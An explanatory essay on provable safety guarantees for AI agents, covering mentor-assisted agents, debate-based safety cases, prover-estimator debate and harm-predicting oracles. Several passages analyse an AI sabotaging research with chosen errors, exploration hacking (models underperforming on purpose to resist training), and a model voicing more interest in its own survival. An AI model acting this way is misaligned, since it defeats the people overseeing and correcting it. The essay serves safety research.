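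The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it over a fixed interval, then picks again. It drops any hypothesis whose probability becomes very low. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates to the advisor if not. The agent can act alone in a state where it has never watched the advisor, as long as the action passes this check.

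For a discount factor γ close enough to 1, the share of achievable reward lost over the agent's whole life is at most

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, t measures the cost of recoverable mistakes in steps of reward, and C is an unspecified constant. The number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so a horizon 10,000 times as long needs only about ten times as many.

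This bound compares the agent with the best policy from the first step, so any reward lost to an early trap counts in full. If the bound is 1% of total reward and an early trap would eliminate half of that total, the agent has at most about a 2% chance of entering it. The result is therefore far more relevant to safety than asymptotic optimality is, even though the loss vanishes only as the horizon grows.

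The bound still falls discouragingly slowly. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1, t = 9 and C set to 1, it reaches 10% only at a horizon of about 3 × 10¹² steps, or about 100,000 years at one decision per second. The agent may do much better than its bound. Kosoy also points out that the algorithm is not anytime, because its settings depend on the chosen horizon.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

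The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, avoids new dangers without being given a description of them. It takes its world models in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It asks a mentor to act if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

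The exploration proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep testing whether the next attempt leads to heaven. The safety proof uses a similar argument to show that a pessimistic agent keeps assuming the next attempt may lead to hell. For any event that has never happened, imagine a world identical to the real one except that all rewards stop forever once the event happens. Until then, predictions are the same in both worlds, so experience can't lower the imaginary world's weight relative to the real one's. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the imaginary world when it computes the worst case, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero.

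The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time on its own is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the initial weight of the true world and c is the weight of the imaginary world relative to it. This is an anytime guarantee. It applies to any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, including events that the designers never thought of.

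Suppose c is 0.001 and the user accepts a 1% risk. Then β must be 0.999999 if w is 0.1, and within 10⁻³⁵ of 1 if w is 10⁻³⁰. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the weight of the true world. But the user can't compute the bound for a danger nobody has described, because calculating c requires a description of the event.

The agent is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the mentor only in the limit, where it also almost never asks for help. It is intractable except with very simple sets of models. The safety theorem covers only unprecedented events, so if the mentor once causes an accident, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it.

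### Is a mentor easier to accept than a limit?

Asymptotic guarantees also require assumptions. BoMAI needs a sealed room, a mentor, an assumption about memory and a set of models that contains the true world, and its theorem still doesn't cover the early part of its run. Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic agent also need the truth to be among their hypotheses. These two finite alternatives therefore mainly add the requirement that the mentor be safe, which seems a good trade if a suitable mentor exists. For the delivery robot, the mentor could be a member of staff with a remote control. The mentor only has to act safely when asked and doesn't have to recognise every danger.

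*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action. With 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess might add an average risk of only 0.0025%, but over a million steps the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 0.001%.

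One safety proof assumes that a mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. The agent asks for help when it intends to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in any sufficiently similar situation. The amount by which the agent's total chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's then goes to zero as the agent's planned lifetime grows.

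The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning reward in worlds with traps and infinitely many states. It replaces the list of hypotheses about the world with a measure of distance between situations, but the cost rises steeply with the number of dimensions needed to describe them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds give:

| Dimensions | Steps with a question, in a life of a million steps | Longer life needed to halve the average loss |
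|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of distance, which amounts to reliably detecting unfamiliar situations, and that remains an open problem. Their bounds might improve greatly if the agent began with a set of recorded examples.

For a robot in familiar corridors, asking a mentor when uncertain is a much better basis for safety than an asymptotic guarantee, even if the bounds are too loose for estimating how often it must ask. This argument is weaker for an agent meant to do things that no person has done. Its designers may have no mentor with a safe record, and without one, the agent must again guess which action is safe in Kosoy's example of two worlds with swapped actions.

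## Can asymptotic guarantees support a safety case for trained AI systems?

Asymptotic guarantees can't yet support a safety case for a trained AI system. The most detailed attempt relies on training a model through debate, and its theorem shows that debaters who play well enough give mostly correct answers. No theorem shows that training produces such debaters. The argument also allows a small share of errors, and a capable model might be able to choose where they occur. Some newer proposals bound the risk at every step, but nobody can yet compute those bounds for a real model.

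### From a proof to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Aircraft and car makers also use them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adapted the idea in *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (May 2025). Its alignment team sketches safety cases for future systems to find which parts of the argument are missing. The team wants to build these cases around asymptotic guarantees, by which it means proofs that a training process with "enough resources" will meet some specification. These resources include good human data, training time and network capacity. It would combine each proof with evidence that real training converges.

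UK AISI prefers asymptotic guarantees to testing alone because tests of today's models may be weak evidence about more capable ones. If a model answered a million test questions without a dishonest answer, that would put its rate of dishonesty below about three in a million, but only for similar questions and only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Full formal verification of a large model would be stronger but may be too hard. UK AISI states that it is "currently far from" being able to build safety cases on asymptotic guarantees.

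### A research agent trained by debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI company that wants an AI agent to do research. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the work with false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

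The company trains the agent through debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human or a simulated human judges the outcome, and the winner earns a reward. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole problem. For example, a dispute about a long program might narrow to which version of a software library the company uses, and a person can look that up.

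The safety case needs four claims:

| Claim | Proposed evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | Rewards have levelled off, and no better strategy remains untried | A way to show that nothing remains untried |
| Debaters who play this well are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases | A proof about the rules of the debate, and tests of human judges | Evidence that judges have no serious systematic biases |
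| The error rate stays low in use | The company keeps debating the agent's work and retraining it | A method for settings where one error is too many |
| Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Assurance that errors can't add up across runs |

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

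Retraining during use also takes time to work. They suggest that the total loss over T decisions could be limited to the order of

L · k · √T + L · ε · T,

where L is the most that one decision can lose, k is the delay before retraining and ε is the error rate after training. Take a million decisions, a delay of 100 decisions and an error rate of one in 10,000. Ignoring constants, the bound then permits a loss equal to about 100,000 worst-case decisions, of which the error rate accounts for only 100. The first term remains the larger one until 10¹² decisions.

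### Flaws that neither side can find

Early forms of debate suffer from the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw is too hard for anyone to locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors.

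Suppose the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the candidates up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which, so it picks one at random, and the dishonest debater divides that range into ten again. After six rounds, the opponent has a one-in-a-million chance of having picked the false claim every time. Training would need about a million debates for this lie to fail once. For this reason, UK AISI wrote in 2025 that theory predicts debate will not converge to approximate honesty.

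Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. In the next round, the prover divides that subclaim, and the estimator's probabilities for the parts imply a new probability for the subclaim. The prover gains if the probability moved in the direction it predicted and loses if it moved the other way. Human judgement settles the last round.

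In the example, the estimator can predict that exactly one of the ten claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. It then rejects the conclusion while giving each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover objects that 90% is too low for a claim, and the claim's truth is then revealed, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. The prover gains nothing on average because it can't find the factor either.

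### What the debate theorem requires

The theorem uses a number ρ that measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim has at most probability e of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρ · e. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion is that most studies do, ρ is 4. A proof with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%.

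If the prover can answer every subclaim and the argument has a known ρ, an honest prover can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of d rounds. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits its average reward to

(share of correct answers) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a smaller η requires a larger estimator. To earn the honest reward, the prover therefore has to answer almost every question correctly. The reward for honesty is also large enough to learn from. With a ρ of 4 and six rounds, it shrinks to the order of one in 4,000, while the older protocol with ten subclaims per round gives one in a million. For a ten-step proof that needs every step, the new protocol has no such advantage.

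If the prover has only sensitive arguments for a true conclusion, the estimator can defeat them all, which makes the method less useful but not unsafe.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but their bound on it is large. The estimator's size is of order

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

for q subclaims per round and questions of n bits, and each step may include running the prover. With four subclaims, five rounds, a ρ of 2 and questions of 1,000 bits, a guarantee of 95% correct answers takes about 10¹⁶ steps, ignoring the constant. An error rate of one in 10,000 takes 250,000 times as many. A trained estimator might manage with far fewer.

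The proof also doesn't provide a way to train the estimator. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. The result holds only on average over questions, so the judge can still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined sensitivity through conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction. A safety case that cited the earlier theorem would have lost part of its evidence.

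### Strategies that training never sees

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. If a debater has a one-in-a-billion chance of using a strong counterargument in each debate, ten million debates have only a 1% chance of containing it. Rewards may level off long before the debater first uses it, and training will look as if it has converged.

A model might also avoid a strategy on purpose so that training can't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to underperform selectively. These models resisted reinforcement learning in biosecurity and AI research tasks while keeping their performance on related ones. The researchers also found that frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they know enough about their training. The experiments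 show that the behaviour is possible, but the researchers had trained the resisting models to do it.

Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the prover and continuing to train its opponent. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover probably had no better strategy available. A similar attack on a frozen copy of KataGo exposed the weakness that self-play had missed. However, the test depends on how well the opponent explores, and an opponent trained from the same model as the prover might avoid the same strategies. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule out exploration hacking and call this a major gap.

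### Random errors and chosen errors

Suppose all this works, and the agent makes an error in one action out of 10,000, or about 100 errors over a million actions. Suppose also that 50 of the million actions are critical, meaning an error in any of them causes a disaster. If the errors are random, the chance that at least one falls on a critical action is about 0.5%. But a model that recognises the critical actions can cause a disaster at any of them by making one of its errors there, and still have the same error rate.

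The difference is even greater if a disaster requires errors in five particular actions. Random errors would occur in all five with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, while a model that can choose where it errs could cause the disaster with only five of its 100 errors. As UK AISI points out, standard learning theory treats failures as random, but the worst case for safety is a model that controls its failures.

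Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and limit their argument to settings where sabotage takes many bad actions. But an average error rate gives weak protection even there. Suppose the million actions are divided into 100 runs of 10,000, each run produces one paper, and sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions in its run. If the 100 errors were spread at random, a given run would have about a one-in-nine-million chance of containing ten or more. A model with the same error rate could instead make no errors in 90 runs and ten in each of the others, sabotaging ten of the 100 papers.

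The company resets the data centre between runs so that the agent can't coordinate them. But each copy of the agent could produce this pattern without communicating, by sabotaging its run with 10% probability. If the company had only the average error rate to rely on, keeping the risk below one in a million per run would require a rate of one in a billion. As a second defence, the sketch proposes debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. This should catch many false papers, unless the judges have a blind spot that the agent knows how to exploit.

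### Predicting harm before acting

Another approach is to treat the agent as untrusted and have a separate system block actions that are too likely to cause harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, to build such a "gatekeeper". The original plan called for proven upper limits on the probability of harm. The revised plan also allows estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" if they incorporate adversarial training.

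The system could submit a record of a randomised calculation that would give the right probability in the limit. A checker then confirms that the random numbers are genuine and that each step is valid. These checks show that the calculation ran correctly, but without a finite-time bound they don't show that it ran for long enough. Dalrymple also asks for a backup policy with stronger safety guarantees, which takes over when verification fails, much like the simple controller in runtime assurance.

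Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove two bounds on harm, one of which holds only eventually and the other at every step. Their oracle has a list of theories about the world and updates the probability of each as data come in. For example, it might have three theories:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is | Product |
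|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.7%, but the eventual bound is 50% because it uses theory C, which has the largest product. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the true theory is on the list, then after some number of observations the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound. The theorem doesn't give that number, so a user can't tell whether the bound already holds.

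The other bound doesn't need independent data. It is the highest chance of harm predicted by any theory that is still plausible. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. In the example, C is plausible if α is 0.01 but not if it is 0.05. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million initially equally likely theories and a δ of 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸.

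Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a game with ten actions, in which too high a reward causes an explosion. There were 1,024 possible reward patterns, so a δ of 5% requires an α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the oracle rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Values in between balanced safety and reward better, but the guarantee is weaker or vacuous there. The theorems also assume exact probabilities, whereas a practical oracle would be a neural network that approximates them, and how to correct for its errors is an open problem.

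A follow-up, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deals with the training of such a network. The proposed predictor learns to approximate the right probabilities from a fixed data set, and training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. Its accuracy is guaranteed only in the limit, and the paper leaves corrections for finite data and computation out of scope. But it does ask whether training could produce a dangerous predictor on the way to a safe limit. At every training step,

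P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion.

R may be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. C may be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but if training happened to multiply the share by 10¹², the bound would allow any level of risk. The paper gives no finished algorithm for preparing the data, so nobody can measure C or R for the proposed system yet. The bound doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, and because it measures danger by what the data suggest, it can miss hazards they don't reveal.

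### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan come from safety assurance, where safety cases originated, and object that AI researchers mostly use them to justify releasing a finished system. In other industries, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision.

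This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, since two of its claims concern training and another concerns retraining during use. But the sketch doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Safety engineers would treat that rate as a residual risk, which a named person or organisation has to accept. British regulation requires such risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that standard, a proof that errors stay below some ε would not be enough if the developer could easily reduce them further.

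UK AISI largely agrees with Feakins and colleagues about formal verification. Both expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks, which is why UK AISI looks to asymptotic guarantees.

### Does longer reasoning make a model safer?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more steps. This is similar to giving a planner more compute, but the effect on safety depends on the task.

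*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that two of OpenAI's early reasoning models became harder to attack when they reasoned for longer. In many of the tests, though not all, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) describes purpose-built tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate, such as simple counting problems with irrelevant details. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, also expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer.

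Wu and colleagues found both effects in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). Longer reasoning protected several open models against attacks when attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When attackers could read it, longer reasoning made the models less secure, because each additional step is another chance to reveal something. If every 100 words had a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret, 1,000 words would leak it about 1% of the time and 10,000 words almost 10% of the time. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

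No limit theorem like UCT's covers a language model's reasoning steps or its training. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus launched in 2026, notes that asymptotic safety guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It plans to prove theorems that make assumptions about the training process and to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It doesn't aim to prove asymptotic guarantees for neural networks.
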